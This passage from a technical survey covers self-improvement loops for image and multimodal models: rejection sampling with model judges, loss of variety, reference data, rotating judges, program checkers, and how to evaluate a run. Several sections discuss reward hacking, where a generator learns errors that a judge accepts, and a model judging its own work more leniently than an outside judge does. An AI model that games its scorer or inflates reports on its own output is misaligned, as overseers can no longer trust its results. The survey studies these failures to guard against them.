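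The answer key may explain the shortening. It checks only the final result, so a lucky guess passes as easily as a full derivation, and guesses probably make up more of the accepted answers when the model can rarely solve a problem properly. This explanation fits another of the study's experiments, in which the model also corrected its failed answers. Discarding answers without written reasoning there raised average accuracy from 42.9% to 44.2%.

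### Giving hard prompts more weight

Guo and colleagues tried four ways of restoring the balance. Two of them adjust the set of answers already sampled. The first keeps at most four correct answers per question. The second repeats the correct answers to a question until there are K of them, so every question with at least one correct answer counts equally.

The other two methods collect more answers. The first makes an extra attempt at a question for each failed attempt. The second takes a correct answer to a hard question, divides it into four steps, and has the model continue from different points in it.

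The table shows percent accuracy after five rounds, averaged over three tests. One test has problems like those in training, and the other two come from different collections.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, K = 8 | Qwen2-VL-7B, K = 16 | InternVL2.5-4B, K = 8 | InternVL2.5-4B, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 31.2 | 31.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary filtering | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
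| At most four answers per question | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Repeating correct answers | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Extra attempts | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Continuing partial answers | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

The best method in each column beat ordinary filtering by 1.8 to 2.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 3.86 points is larger because it covers only the test that resembles the training problems, again using the best method for each setting. Choosing the best of four methods by their test scores also inflates the result somewhat. Still, 14 of the 16 rebalanced runs beat ordinary filtering, and repeating the correct answers takes little enough extra work to be worth trying.

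That method reduced the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. But the easy questions were still useful. Going further and removing every question that the model always answered correctly gave the Qwen model a score of 41.8% on problems like those in training, compared with 43.0% for ordinary filtering.

Combining answers from several rounds also helped. The InternVL model averaged 49.7% when trained on eight answers per question from each of five rounds, and 48.1% when trained on 40 answers per question sampled at once. The researchers had expected answers from different rounds to vary more. Also repeating the correct answers to hard questions raised the average to 51.5%.

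Rebalancing requires more care with a multimodal judge than with an answer key, because false acceptances are concentrated on hard prompts. The frog judge, for example, accepts 90% of correct pictures and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of the pictures for a prompt are correct, only 19% of the accepted pictures will be correct. Repeating those pictures until the prompt has eight examples would mostly repeat errors. Developers who rebalance should therefore use a strict filter or check the pictures a second time before repeating them.

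### Questions with no correct answers

Three of the four methods need at least one correct answer to work with. But in *Learn to Think*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed all ten attempts on more than 40% of the problems in a geometry set.

The VISTA method reuses failed attempts, assuming that their early steps are often sound. The model rereads a failed answer with the order of the picture and the question swapped. It finds the first token that is no longer among its five most likely choices, replaces it with its top choice, drops everything after it, and generates three new continuations from there. The method keeps the new answers that match an answer key.

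VISTA also has a filter meant to remove correct answers that ignore the picture. It measures how much of the model's attention falls on the picture while the model writes. Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. The filter drops answers whose attention to the picture is more than half a standard deviation below the average for that question. Attention is an indirect sign that a model is using a picture, but training on the answers with the lowest attention led to much worse results.

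After three rounds, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% on two medical tests and one geometry test, compared with 62.6% with ordinary filtering. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 68.9% and 66.3%. The paper's headline gain of 13.66 points for the smaller model is measured against a model trained only on a small starting set, and ordinary filtering accounts for 10.35 of those points.

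### Skills outside the training prompts

Filtering can also narrow the range of tasks a model handles well. Zhong and colleagues trained the smaller model for one round on medical questions and tested it on the medical parts of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. Ordinary filtering reduced its accuracy from 16.3% to 14.0%, while VISTA raised it to 17.6%. Training on geometry with ordinary filtering reduced accuracy on MathVerse, another mathematics test, from 17.1% to 15.5%, while VISTA raised it to 21.8%.

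In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, ordinary filtering raised scores on both tests that used different problems. With K = 8, the Qwen model's score on MathVerse rose from 22.5% to 27.8%. Guo and colleagues took their training problems from several sources, whereas Zhong and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset. That may explain why the results differed, although the two studies also used different models and starting points.

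A model can still lose skills that the prompts leave out, even when a filter checks every training picture. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, trained BAGEL for three rounds to draw and read charts. BAGEL wrote programs that drew the training charts, and a checker compared each chart with its specification. Accuracy on their chart-drawing benchmark rose from 26.6% to 31.7%, but the MMMU score fell in every round, from 52.1 to 48.9.

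Other general abilities did not decline. The score for drawing ordinary objects rose from 82.9 to 84.6, and the score on free-form questions about pictures rose from 50.3 to 57.1. The second gain may be partly due to the model writing longer answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the MMMU decline to the training mix, since only 5% of the data for understanding images came from outside their chart tasks. The decline was much milder than in *UniCorn*, where the model's understanding of images collapsed after training on selected pictures alone.

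Wang and colleagues also aimed most of each round's data at the model's current weaknesses and spread a fifth of it evenly to maintain earlier skills. After two rounds, this beat an even spread by only 0.6 points on their own benchmark and 1.7 on another. The accuracy of the training charts had a much larger effect.

### What researchers have measured with real judges

No published study seems to have measured how varied a generator's pictures were after each of several rounds of selection by a multimodal judge. DreamSync ran three rounds with such judges but reported no measure of variety.

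The closest evidence over several rounds comes from *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a critic. When a picture failed to match its prompt, the critic wrote a more explicit prompt. The generator then learned to respond to the original prompt as it would to the new one.

Besides making corrections, the critic added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested to between 59% and 74% of the prompts it rewrote. The rewritten prompts were more than twice as long as the originals. To test whether the generator would learn such additions, Li and colleagues told the critic to include warm sunset light in every rewritten prompt. The share of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that showed a sunset rose from 2.2% at the start to more than 80% by the fifth round. In one version of the method, the latest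 generator also supplied the training targets for the next round, and the share reached 98% within two rounds.

This is strong evidence that a multimodal critic's habits can come to dominate a generator's output, but the researchers had planted the habit, and it entered through the rewritten prompts. Selection could spread a habit almost as fast only if the judge's preference were extreme. If a judge always picked a sunset when one of eight candidates had one, and the generator learned perfectly, the share of outputs with a sunset would go from 2.2% to 16%, then to 76%, and then to nearly 100%. A weaker preference would take longer.

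Even without the planted instruction, a small bias in the rewritten prompts could grow in the generator's pictures. In one run with the ordinary critic, 4.5% of the rewritten prompts mentioned warm light, and 25.9% of the trained generator's pictures showed a sunset. Random mistakes did less damage. When Li and colleagues replaced a quarter of the critic's comments with comments meant for other prompts, the generator improved slightly less, but sunsets did not become more common.

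Reinforcement learning gives clearer measurements of this narrowing, although it can change a generator more than filtering does. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that the diversity score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 79.0 to 39.2 after reinforcement learning on PickScore, the trained preference model, and to 41.5 after training on a different preference model, HPSv2. Both models score pictures for human appeal, and a developer might use either one in a best-of-K filter, which should also reduce diversity.

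*Break Step* (2026) tracked the variety of text that language models produced over repeated rounds of self-training. In each round, a model wrote 4,200 passages, a quality filter kept half, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those. All eight models lost variety in their wording, but at different speeds. In runs that reused the same random seed every round, some StableLM models lost it fastest and SmolLM2-1.7B slowest. Image generators may also differ, so a rate measured on one may not apply to another.

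### Cases where variety held up

Variety does not have to fall if new material keeps entering the loop. *From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026) measured the average dissimilarity of training images, which was 0.835 in the original data and 0.847, 0.864 and 0.847 over three rounds. That system finds and edits existing images instead of relying on its own generator, so it kept adding new images. The measurement covers only the training images, though, and a model's answers can become less varied even while its training images stay diverse.

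On the website Picbreeder, people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites, producing a collection known for its variety. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) had vision-language models make the choices over 2,000 sessions, to test whether they could keep the pictures interesting over a long series of choices. The human collection scored better than the models' on most measures, and random choices scored worst on nearly all of them.

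Selection can therefore help a system find varied pictures, at least when each choice leads to new variations. The generator in a rejection-sampling loop has no built-in source of such variations. The experiment also suggests that the vision-language models were worse than people at choosing pictures that lead to new ones. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5.

### Isn't losing variety the purpose?

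A filter is supposed to remove outputs, so some loss of variety means that it is working. Suppose half of a generator's frog pictures are wrong, and the correct half splits evenly between photographs and watercolours. After several rounds, 10% of the pictures are wrong, 80% are correct photographs and 10% are correct watercolours. The developer wanted fewer wrong pictures, but did not intend watercolours to fall from a half to a ninth of the correct ones. A diversity score for all the pictures would mix the two changes. Comparing only the correct pictures before and after isolates the unintended loss of variety.

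*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* found both kinds of loss in a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained by reinforcement learning on an object detector's score. By its measure, 32 pictures for the same prompt counted as 4.3 clearly different pictures when the original model made them and 3.1 when the trained model did. The correct pictures had also become more alike, so removing errors does not explain the whole drop.

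Ordinary self-training has a less consistent effect. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained a language model for one round on its own unfiltered solutions to programming problems. They then measured the average structural difference between programs that passed the tests, where 0 means identical. It fell from 0.072 to 0.043 on one benchmark but rose slightly on two others, from 0.051 to 0.058 and from 0.057 to 0.073.

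Improvement doesn't have to reduce acceptable variety, either. One version of Li and colleagues' method trains the generator on the correction alone. The critic's rewritten prompt appears twice, once with the correct detail ("four monkeys") and once with the mistake ("three monkeys"), and the generator learns from the difference between its responses to the two. Everything else in the rewritten prompt, including the sunset, largely cancels out. With the critic biased toward sunsets, the score for matching prompts rose from 19.6 to 30.2, while sunsets stayed at 2.4%. Filtering pictures can't isolate the correction this way, because the generator learns a kept picture's lighting and style along with the right number of monkeys.

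Whether the loss of variety matters depends partly on the use. A developer who needs one picture with the right number of frogs may not mind that the model produces only photographs. The loss matters more to a service that offers users four pictures to choose from, and to anyone who plans another round of selection. If the candidates for a hard prompt are nearly identical, eight attempts offer little more than one. Wu and colleagues saw this kind of loss over ten attempts in their visual maths experiments.

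Fithian and colleagues showed that training can also reverse this trade-off. They asked the model to write five solutions to each problem in sequence, each different from the ones before. They then trained the model on all five as if it had written each without seeing the others. On one benchmark, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 75.7% to 73.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 85.1% to 96.0%.

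## Ways to keep a run from drifting

No single safeguard prevents every failure. For example, reference data keeps the mix of styles stable but can also preserve errors, while an outside check removes errors but doesn't help maintain variety. The table lists the safeguards that most directly address each failure.

| Failure | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Styles drift towards the judge's taste | Reference data, or several judges used in turn | Slower improvement, or the search for judges that really disagree |
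| The judge misses a type of error | An outside check, or a second judge that must also accept | Programs can test few requirements, and a second judge rejects more good candidates |
| Training tasks become repetitive | A reward for diversity | A measure of similarity is needed |
| The model loses skills that the prompts leave out | General data in every round | Less room for the target skill |
| Hard prompts drop out of the training set | More weight for hard prompts | More false acceptances |
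| A judge favours its own outputs | A panel of judges | More model calls |

### Mixing in reference data

The simplest safeguard is to train each round on the selected outputs plus a fixed share of other data. This reference data can be real pictures or samples from the starting generator. Ferbach and colleagues describe the mix with a number λ, the amount of selected data per unit of reference data. If the generator learns the mix exactly, one round gives

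new probability of y = 1/(1 + λ) × probability of y in the reference data + λ/(1 + λ) × probability of y among the selected outputs

With λ = 1/2, a third of the training data comes from selection and two thirds is reference data.

This keeps the share of each kind of output from falling below 1/(1 + λ) of its share in the reference data, however low the judge scores it. In the previous section's example, photographs and watercolours start out equally common, the judge scores photographs 0.2 points higher, and K is large. If the reference data is half photographs and half watercolours, the output settles as follows.

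| Selected share of the training data | λ | Photographs in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no reference data | 100% |
| 80% | 4 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 54.9% |
| 33% | 1/2 | 52.5% |

Even a fifth of reference data prevents the watercolours from disappearing. With λ = 1/2, the drift is nearly over after three rounds.

The generator can still improve. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if it starts out matching the reference data, then in every later round

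average of e^score ≥ reference average + λ/(1 + λ)³ × (K − 1)/K × variance of e^score in the reference data / e^(highest score)

The factor λ/(1 + λ)³ is largest at λ = 1/2, where it is 0.148. The guaranteed improvement is then about 15% of what the corresponding formula gives for one round without reference data. The guarantee is a lower bound, so the real improvement can be larger.

A second result limits how far the generator can move. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

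KL(generator, reference data) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The condition on λ arises because one round of selection makes any output at most K times as likely. If selected data makes up less than 1/K of the mix, this amplification can't compound without limit. For K = 8, selected data has to stay below one eighth of the mix. At λ = 0.1, or about 9% selected data, the bound is 1.2 nats, which is how far a single round of best-of-8 moves a generator without reference data. A smaller K relaxes the condition, and for K = 2 selected data can make up almost half.

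Few developers would want a training set with so little selected data, and a larger share of it may work well even without the guarantee. Ferbach and colleagues used λ = 1/2 in their CIFAR-10 experiment, which the guarantee covers only for K = 2. They kept one picture in 20, so they probably chose from sets larger than that. The ten classes still stayed roughly equal in size, and the average score rose before levelling off. FID changed much less than in the run without real photographs, where most of its increase came from the uneven class sizes.

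### Real pictures or the generator's own samples?

Samples from the starting generator are easy to get, but they bring its errors back in every round. For example, the frog generator's pictures are 60% good, 35% visibly wrong and 5% five-legged, and the judge accepts 90%, 10% and 95% of these, respectively. The table shows the generator's output after three rounds, assuming perfect learning.

| Training data | Good | Visibly wrong | Five legs |
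|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pictures only | 91.0% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| One third selected, two thirds from the starting generator | 69.5% | 24.5% | 6.0% |
| One third selected, two thirds correct photographs | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Adding the starting generator's samples to each round's training data slows the spread of the frogs' extra leg, but it also keeps most of the visible errors that the judge had been removing. Real photographs slow the spread more and keep fewer of those errors. Because real frogs almost never have five legs, adding photographs each round dilutes the error faster than the judge's selections spread it.

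The last row is too optimistic, because a generator that learned this well from photographs would hardly need a judge. Real pictures that match unusual prompts are also scarce. A developer who can't find photographs of exactly seven frogs has to add photographs of other things, which protect realism and general skills more than they improve counting. Lee and colleagues limited their generator's loss of realism this way.

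Outputs from earlier rounds can't replace real data. Ferbach and colleagues show that, without selection, a generator retrained on a fixed-proportion mix of outputs from all its earlier versions stops changing, so it can't move back towards the real distribution.

Reference data can't correct a judge's preferences either, as the experiment with deliberately corrupted preferences showed.

### Using several judges in turn

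If real data is unavailable, a developer can use the random switching between two scores that Falahati and colleagues analysed. Let q be the probability of drawing the first score. For large K, one round gives

new probability of y = old probability of y × [q × e^(first score) / average of e^(first score) + (1 − q) × e^(second score) / average of e^(second score)]

Averaging the two scores first would instead favour compromises. Suppose one judge gives photographs 3 points and watercolours 0, and the other does the reverse. Both give 2 points to photographs with a painted background. The averages are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so repeated selection by the average score leaves only the photographs with painted backgrounds. When the judges take turns, these images die out because each judge strongly favours its preferred style. Once ordinary photographs and watercolours dominate in equal numbers, the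 average of e^score is (e³ + e⁰)/2 ≈ 10.5 for each judge, so each round multiplies the share of painted backgrounds by e²/10.5 ≈ 0.7.

The example also shows when the method fails. If both judges gave the painted backgrounds 2.5 points, the multiplier would be 1.16, and the compromise would eventually replace both styles. The proof therefore assumes that all other outputs keep becoming less common. It also assumes that the judges' sets of favourites do not overlap and that the generator already produces outputs from both. The researchers saw the same failure in a simulation with points on a plane, where the points merged into a single group when the judges' favourite positions were less than about 2 units apart.

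Falahati and colleagues then ran the CIFAR-10 set-up for 25 rounds with up to five scores, each favouring one class of object. They measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is 0 if every picture belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

| Preferences, used equally often | Class entropy | Equivalent number of classes | FID |
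|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two | 1.10 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three | 1.36 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Four | 1.67 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| Five | 1.69 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

More preferences clearly helped, but even five preserved the equivalent of only about half the classes. The method protects only what at least one judge prefers, so other styles can still disappear.

The weights also had to be nearly equal. In theory, when preferences are well separated, a judge used for 30% of selections keeps about 30% of the output, giving an entropy of at least 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.04, an almost complete collapse, compared with 0.79 when the judge was used for 40% of selections. A real generator evidently deviates from the theory when one judge dominates, so equal weights are safer.

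Another test replaced the artificial scores with three that developers use: PickScore, ImageReward and a model that rates the looks of a picture. This partly fills the gap in measurements over several rounds with real judges. PickScore and ImageReward are multimodal, but they are small scoring models, and the generator drew only CIFAR-sized pictures. With a single judge, FID ended at roughly 60 to 72 and the variety of the pictures collapsed. Pairs of judges gave 52 to 58, and all three gave about 44. The pictures kept their range of scores mainly on the measures used for selection. For example, selecting with PickScore and ImageReward did not preserve variety in looks.

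The same approach worked for text. Falahati and colleagues retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for 30 rounds on answers chosen for helpfulness, for safety, or for each in turn. Selecting for only one goal made the model worse at the other. Alternating between the two kept the model competitive on both, and the share of distinct word pairs stayed near 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for a single goal.

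Having judges take turns works for differences in taste but not for errors. Suppose one judge accepts 95% of pictures of five-legged frogs and another accepts 10%. If they take turns, 52.5% of these pictures get through. If both have to accept a picture and their mistakes are independent, only 9.5% do. A developer should therefore require every correctness judge to accept a picture, and let judges take turns only when choosing among the pictures that pass. Taking turns at this second stage uses no more judge calls than a single taste judge would.

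### Letting a program decide what is correct

Adding judges can't remove an error that all of them miss. For charts, diagrams and other pictures that code can draw, a developer can use a program instead of the model to judge samples. The October 2026 chart study by Wang and colleagues is the most complete test of this approach in a multimodal loop.

The starting model was a version of BAGEL already trained to write plotting programs, draw charts and answer questions about them. Each round began by testing the model for weaknesses. The model drew charts for 336 requests, then answered detailed questions about its own drawings, and a program compared the answers with the requests. The model also read correct charts drawn by code, so any error it reported there was a misreading. The researchers used the rate of these misreadings to correct the test results.

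Fixed rules then determined what the model practised. For each chart specification, the model wrote two programs. A sandbox ran them and recorded exactly what they drew, and a checker compared the data, text, colours, axes, layout and readability with the specification. The first program that passed supplied the training picture. This is rejection sampling with K = 2, except that the candidates are programs.

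When the candidates are code instead of images, the image generator never has to draw a correct chart by chance. If the model can write code for a chart that it can't yet draw, the code supplies the missing example. Selection alone can only amplify what a generator already produces. Using code avoids that limit, but the method is then limited by the model's programming ability.

Each round used 21,000 newly verified charts. These made up 70% of the picture-drawing data, and the rest was earlier charts, general images and editing examples. The researchers also made charts with one deliberate error, such as two swapped colours, and trained the model to report what these charts actually showed. One round took 704 training steps on 32 GPUs.

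The main benchmark had 840 charts and 52,169 questions. A separate vision-language model answered the questions from the generated charts. When given correct charts, it answered 98.3% of the questions correctly. Over three rounds, the share of questions with the requested answer rose from 26.6% to 29.9%, then 30.8%, then 31.7%. On the chart part of another benchmark, StructT2IBench, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 26.7%.

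The controls ran for about two rounds, so the table compares them with the full method at that point.

| Training data | Main benchmark | StructT2IBench charts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 11.0% |
| More of the original data | 27.3% | 11.5% |
| New verified charts, spread evenly | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| New verified charts, aimed at the starting model's weaknesses | 31.1% | 24.1% |
| New verified charts, aimed at the current model's weaknesses | 30.8% | 25.3% |

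Extra training on the old data helped little, so the gain came from the new charts. Repeating the test for weaknesses each round slightly lowered the score on one benchmark and slightly raised it on the other.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to verified construction, but the controls support only part of that claim. The controls show that new charts drawn by code help. None of them used unchecked new charts for training, so they don't show how much harm such charts would have done.

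### What correct examples did not fix

The overall score hides large differences between details. These are some of the 25 categories on the main benchmark.

| Detail | Questions | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legend | 272 | 20.2% | 54.8% |
| Title | 1,960 | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Number format | 840 | 16.3% | 42.4% |
| Axis titles | 3,528 | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Value shown by a bar or other mark | 14,421 | 0.4% | 3.0% |
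| Data labels | 5,712 | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Panel letters | 1,680 | 80.9% | 73.4% |
| Number of heatmap rows | 56 | 33.9% | 21.4% |

After three rounds, the model still drew the right value only 3% of the time, even though the benchmark accepted values within 5 units or 10% of the target. Judge error does not explain this, because the judge read 96.5% of these values correctly from correct charts. The cause may be that a bar of slightly the wrong height changes so few pixels that training hardly penalises it. The drop on heatmaps was only seven questions, and the training tasks did not include heatmaps. The decline on panel letters is clearer evidence that a skill got worse.

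The study also shows why the model's own verdicts would have been a poor filter. On a set of 555 charts, the share of requirements met rose from 41.5% to 53.0% over two rounds when the model scored its own work. Under the separate judge, it rose less than half as much, from 38.9% to 44.2%. The scores differed most on chart type. After one round, the share of chart-type questions passed rose from 45.8% to 90.8% by the model's own scoring, but only from 68.5% to 71.8% by the separate judge's.

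This happened even as the model got better at finding deliberate errors in charts drawn by code, where its accuracy on the altered detail rose from 60.0% to 95.2% over three rounds. A judge can therefore improve on a test set while becoming more lenient towards the generator's own work. In the chart study, this leniency could misdirect the practice but could not put a wrong chart into the training set, because the study never used the model's verdicts to decide which charts were correct.

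Outside checks can also have errors. The first version of the checker rejected almost every line chart whose program plotted category names directly. The researchers fixed this before training. Otherwise, the data would have contained almost no such charts.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model's programming barely improved. The share of its test programs that ran rose from 65.5% at the start to 66.0% at the end. Training the drawing and reading parts separately slightly reduced the decline on MMMU after one round, but removed most of the improvement in drawing. Accuracy on StructT2IBench was 11.7%, compared with 20.6% when the parts were trained together.

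### Correct tasks can still be repetitive

Even when a program guarantees that an answer is right, the question may not be worth practising. Heng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EVE*, tested both the correctness of answers and the value of questions for practice, using a model that answers questions about pictures. They trained it with reinforcement learning rather than filtering and fine-tuning, but their findings about training data are still relevant.

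One copy of the model is given a photograph and writes a program that edits it, along with four different settings for the program. Running the program with each setting produces four edited pictures. A second copy is given the original, the code and the edited pictures, and must match each picture to its setting. The correct matches are known without anyone's judgment because the pictures come from running the code.

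The copy that writes the programs earns a reward if they run properly and if the other copy solves the resulting questions about half of the time. The difficulty reward is

1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

so a question that the second copy always or never solves earns nothing. A diversity term penalises programs that closely resemble others written for the same photograph. The system also keeps the 50 best programs as examples for later ones, starting from four handwritten ones.

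Over three rounds of training with executed programs, Qwen3-VL-8B's average on eight benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 68.4. VisPlay, a method that treats the model's own confident answers as correct, reached 67.7. The difference is small, and VisPlay was slightly ahead after the first round. But its score dipped in the second, while the model trained with executed programs improved in every round.

The researchers then removed parts of the reward and compared averages on four of the benchmarks after three rounds.

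| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| No training | 68.79 |
| Full method | 70.48 |
| Without the diversity term | 69.40 |
| Without the diversity and difficulty terms | 68.57 |

Removing the diversity term reduced the gain by almost two thirds. With both terms removed, the model ended up slightly worse than it started, even though the answers it trained on were still correct. A developer who relies on an outside check therefore also needs to control which tasks go into the training set.

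In the full method, the programs and edited pictures became more varied over the rounds. But progress stopped after four or five rounds. Heng and colleagues note that a model can't learn much about physics or complex arrangements of objects from flat image edits. A richer environment, such as a 3D rendering engine, might extend the range of tasks.

### Distance penalties and diversity bonuses

Reinforcement learning offers two further safeguards, a penalty for moving away from a reference model and a bonus for variety. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) refined both for image generators.

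A penalty on every picture limits reward hacking but also slows learning. They therefore apply it to only about 10% of the pictures, those whose score looks suspicious. For each picture, they calculate

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the main score − average share it beats on two other scores

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the main score but only 45% on the other scores has a suspicion score of 0.50. The method also occasionally resets the reference model to the current generator, so an outdated reference does not hold back progress.

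To keep the pictures varied, the method converts each one into a list of features and measures its distance from the most similar other picture for the same prompt. It multiplies the learning signal by this distance only for pictures that score above average, so an unusual but bad picture gets no bonus.

The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. Training did not use HPSv3, a preference model. Higher is better in every column.

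| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Penalty on suspicious pictures only | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| The same, with the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The full method reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and produced more varied pictures than the original generator. Its HPSv3 score was still below the original's, so the method reduced the side effects without eliminating them. He and colleagues note that the method depends on additional scoring models, which may require too much compute for video.

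A developer who filters could adapt both ideas, although the study didn't test this. The developer could drop candidates that the main judge ranks far higher than the other judges do, or have a person review them. Once candidates have passed the correctness check, the developer could prefer those least like the others for the same prompt. Resetting the reference is riskier over a long run, because each reset lets the generator move further from where it started. Reference data from a fixed source doesn't have this problem.

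## How to tell whether a run worked and when to stop

Each round produces a pass rate and an average score with no extra work. Both tend to rise over a run, as the pass rate did in *DreamSync*. They could rise because the generator has improved or because it has learned to make errors the judge accepts.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good candidates throughout, and retraining raises the pass rate from 48% to 62%. At least three explanations could account for the increase.

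| | Good candidates | Bad candidates accepted | Pass rate | Good share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40% | 20% | 48% | 75% |
| After, if the generator improved | 60% | 20% | 62% | 87% |
| After, if it stayed the same | 40% | 43% | 62% | 58% |
| After, if it got worse | 30% | 50% | 62% | 44% |

People could tell these cases apart by checking 50 accepted pictures, of which about 44, 29 or 22 would be good.

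Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, measured how often a loop's own report is wrong. They ran self-improvement loops for a simulated robot arm and a simulated self-driving system, and compared each reported gain with the gain on a test hidden from the loop. The robot loop used rejection sampling, with a trained classifier as the judge. In 5 of 90 robot rounds and 10 of 45 driving rounds, the loop reported a gain but the hidden test showed a loss.

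The difference between the two gains has two parts:

reported gain − hidden-test gain = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error is the part of the reported gain that comes from wrong scores on the loop's own data. In one round with a robot, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures because an object held at the edge of a basket looks like a success. The transfer gap is the part of the gain that is real on that data but does not carry over to new conditions. Some driving models scored about 0.05 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the loop's own data but 0.08 to 0.11 lower in a city they had not trained on. A judge that scored the loop's own data perfectly would still have kept 8 of 15 of these models.

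A test therefore needs both a different judge and different prompts, as in DreamSync's second benchmark. A stronger judge alone may not be enough. Huang and colleagues rescored the robot attempts with four vision-language models and a robot reward model. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted 3% of the misleading failures but recognised 69% of the real successes. All five made the right keep-or-discard decision less often than the loop's own classifier.

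### An audit of a 3D furniture generator

*Judging to Improve* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) audited an attempt to improve the furniture generated by TRELLIS, an open model that turns a photo into a 3D object. One vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged the training examples. InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model from a different family that took no part in training, compared the retrained model's objects with the original's. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

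The researchers had already tested these two judges on objects from two other generators, in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (2026). The judges agreed on 83% of 120 pairs, compared with 51% expected by chance. That is about two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa). No people checked the verdicts, so some of the agreement could come from shared errors.

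Three problems appeared only when the researchers used the judge for training:

- **Too many images.** When the training judge saw the input photo and several views, seven images in all, it chose by position every time. The researchers cut this to one image per candidate.
- **Flattering pictures.** The first renderings drew each object as a cloud of soft blobs, which hid holes in its surface. The researchers switched to four views of the bare surface, coloured by the direction it faces.
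- **No reference.** Without the input photo, the judge can prefer a clean object that doesn't match it. Removing the photo to solve the first problem left the judge exposed to this one. The researchers added calibration tests, but these can't tell the judge what the photo showed.

The training judge's preferences also gave a filter almost no basis for selecting between candidates. When TRELLIS made two versions of the same piece of furniture, the judge's choice changed with the order for 15 of 16 pairs, or 94%. In the earlier study, which used different generators, the rate was about 26%. Asaria and colleagues suggest that the rate approaches 100% when two candidates are equally good. But random guessing would reverse only about half of the verdicts, so 94% means that the judge nearly always chose the same position.

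Fine-tuning on the judge's top choices, the closest of the six methods to rejection sampling, won none of the comparisons on eight new pieces of furniture. For preference training, the researchers created a clearer contrast by pairing normal objects with deliberately poor ones made in 2 sampling steps instead of 25. The training judge preferred the normal objects 89% of the time, but the retrained models still won no comparisons. The best result came from a small add-on that repaired the model's reading of badly damaged photos. It won 50% of comparisons, which the researchers call parity with the original model, but their target was 65%.

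A 50% win rate on eight objects is compatible with a true rate from 22% to 78%. The same method had scored 100% on two objects. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 65% from 50% would require about 85 objects.

It is also unclear whether 50% means parity. The researchers attribute the 0% results on undamaged photos to verdicts that changed with the order, so such verdicts apparently counted as failures to win. If the same rule applied here, the add-on won four comparisons but may have lost fewer than four. Reporting wins, losses and reversals separately would have settled this.

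In the control comparisons, the evaluation judge preferred objects made from clean photos to those made from damaged ones 83% to 100% of the time, except at the medium level of damage, where the figure was only 50%. This makes the add-on's 25% win rate at that level hard to interpret. In another run, one setting seemed to produce a win, but the training error and geometry measurements showed that the model had broken down.

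### What diversity measures miss

Researchers use several measures of variety, and each has its own blind spot.

**Class entropy**, which Falahati and colleagues used, measures how evenly outputs spread over a set of categories. Dividing it by its highest possible value gives a scale from 0 to 1:

class entropy = −(sum of share × log share) / log(number of categories)

*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measures the diversity of generated pictures by having GPT-4o sort them according to questions such as what shape a cookie is. In one example, 98% of the cookies were round. Twelve image generators had an average diversity score of only 0.44 for pictures from a single prompt, so a developer needs to know the starting score before blaming selection for a low one. The measure misses any feature the questions don't cover.

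**Average pairwise distance** is the mean distance between every pair of pictures, after each picture is converted into a list of features. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) show in *Measuring Diversity* that it can be higher for clumped points than for spread-out ones. For 16 points in a square, it is highest (0.91) with four points at each corner, and only 0.71 when the points are spread across the square.

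**The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, estimates the effective number of different items. It starts from a table of the similarities between all n pictures, where 1 means identical, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of this table measure how much each independent pattern of similarity contributes, and they add up to 1:

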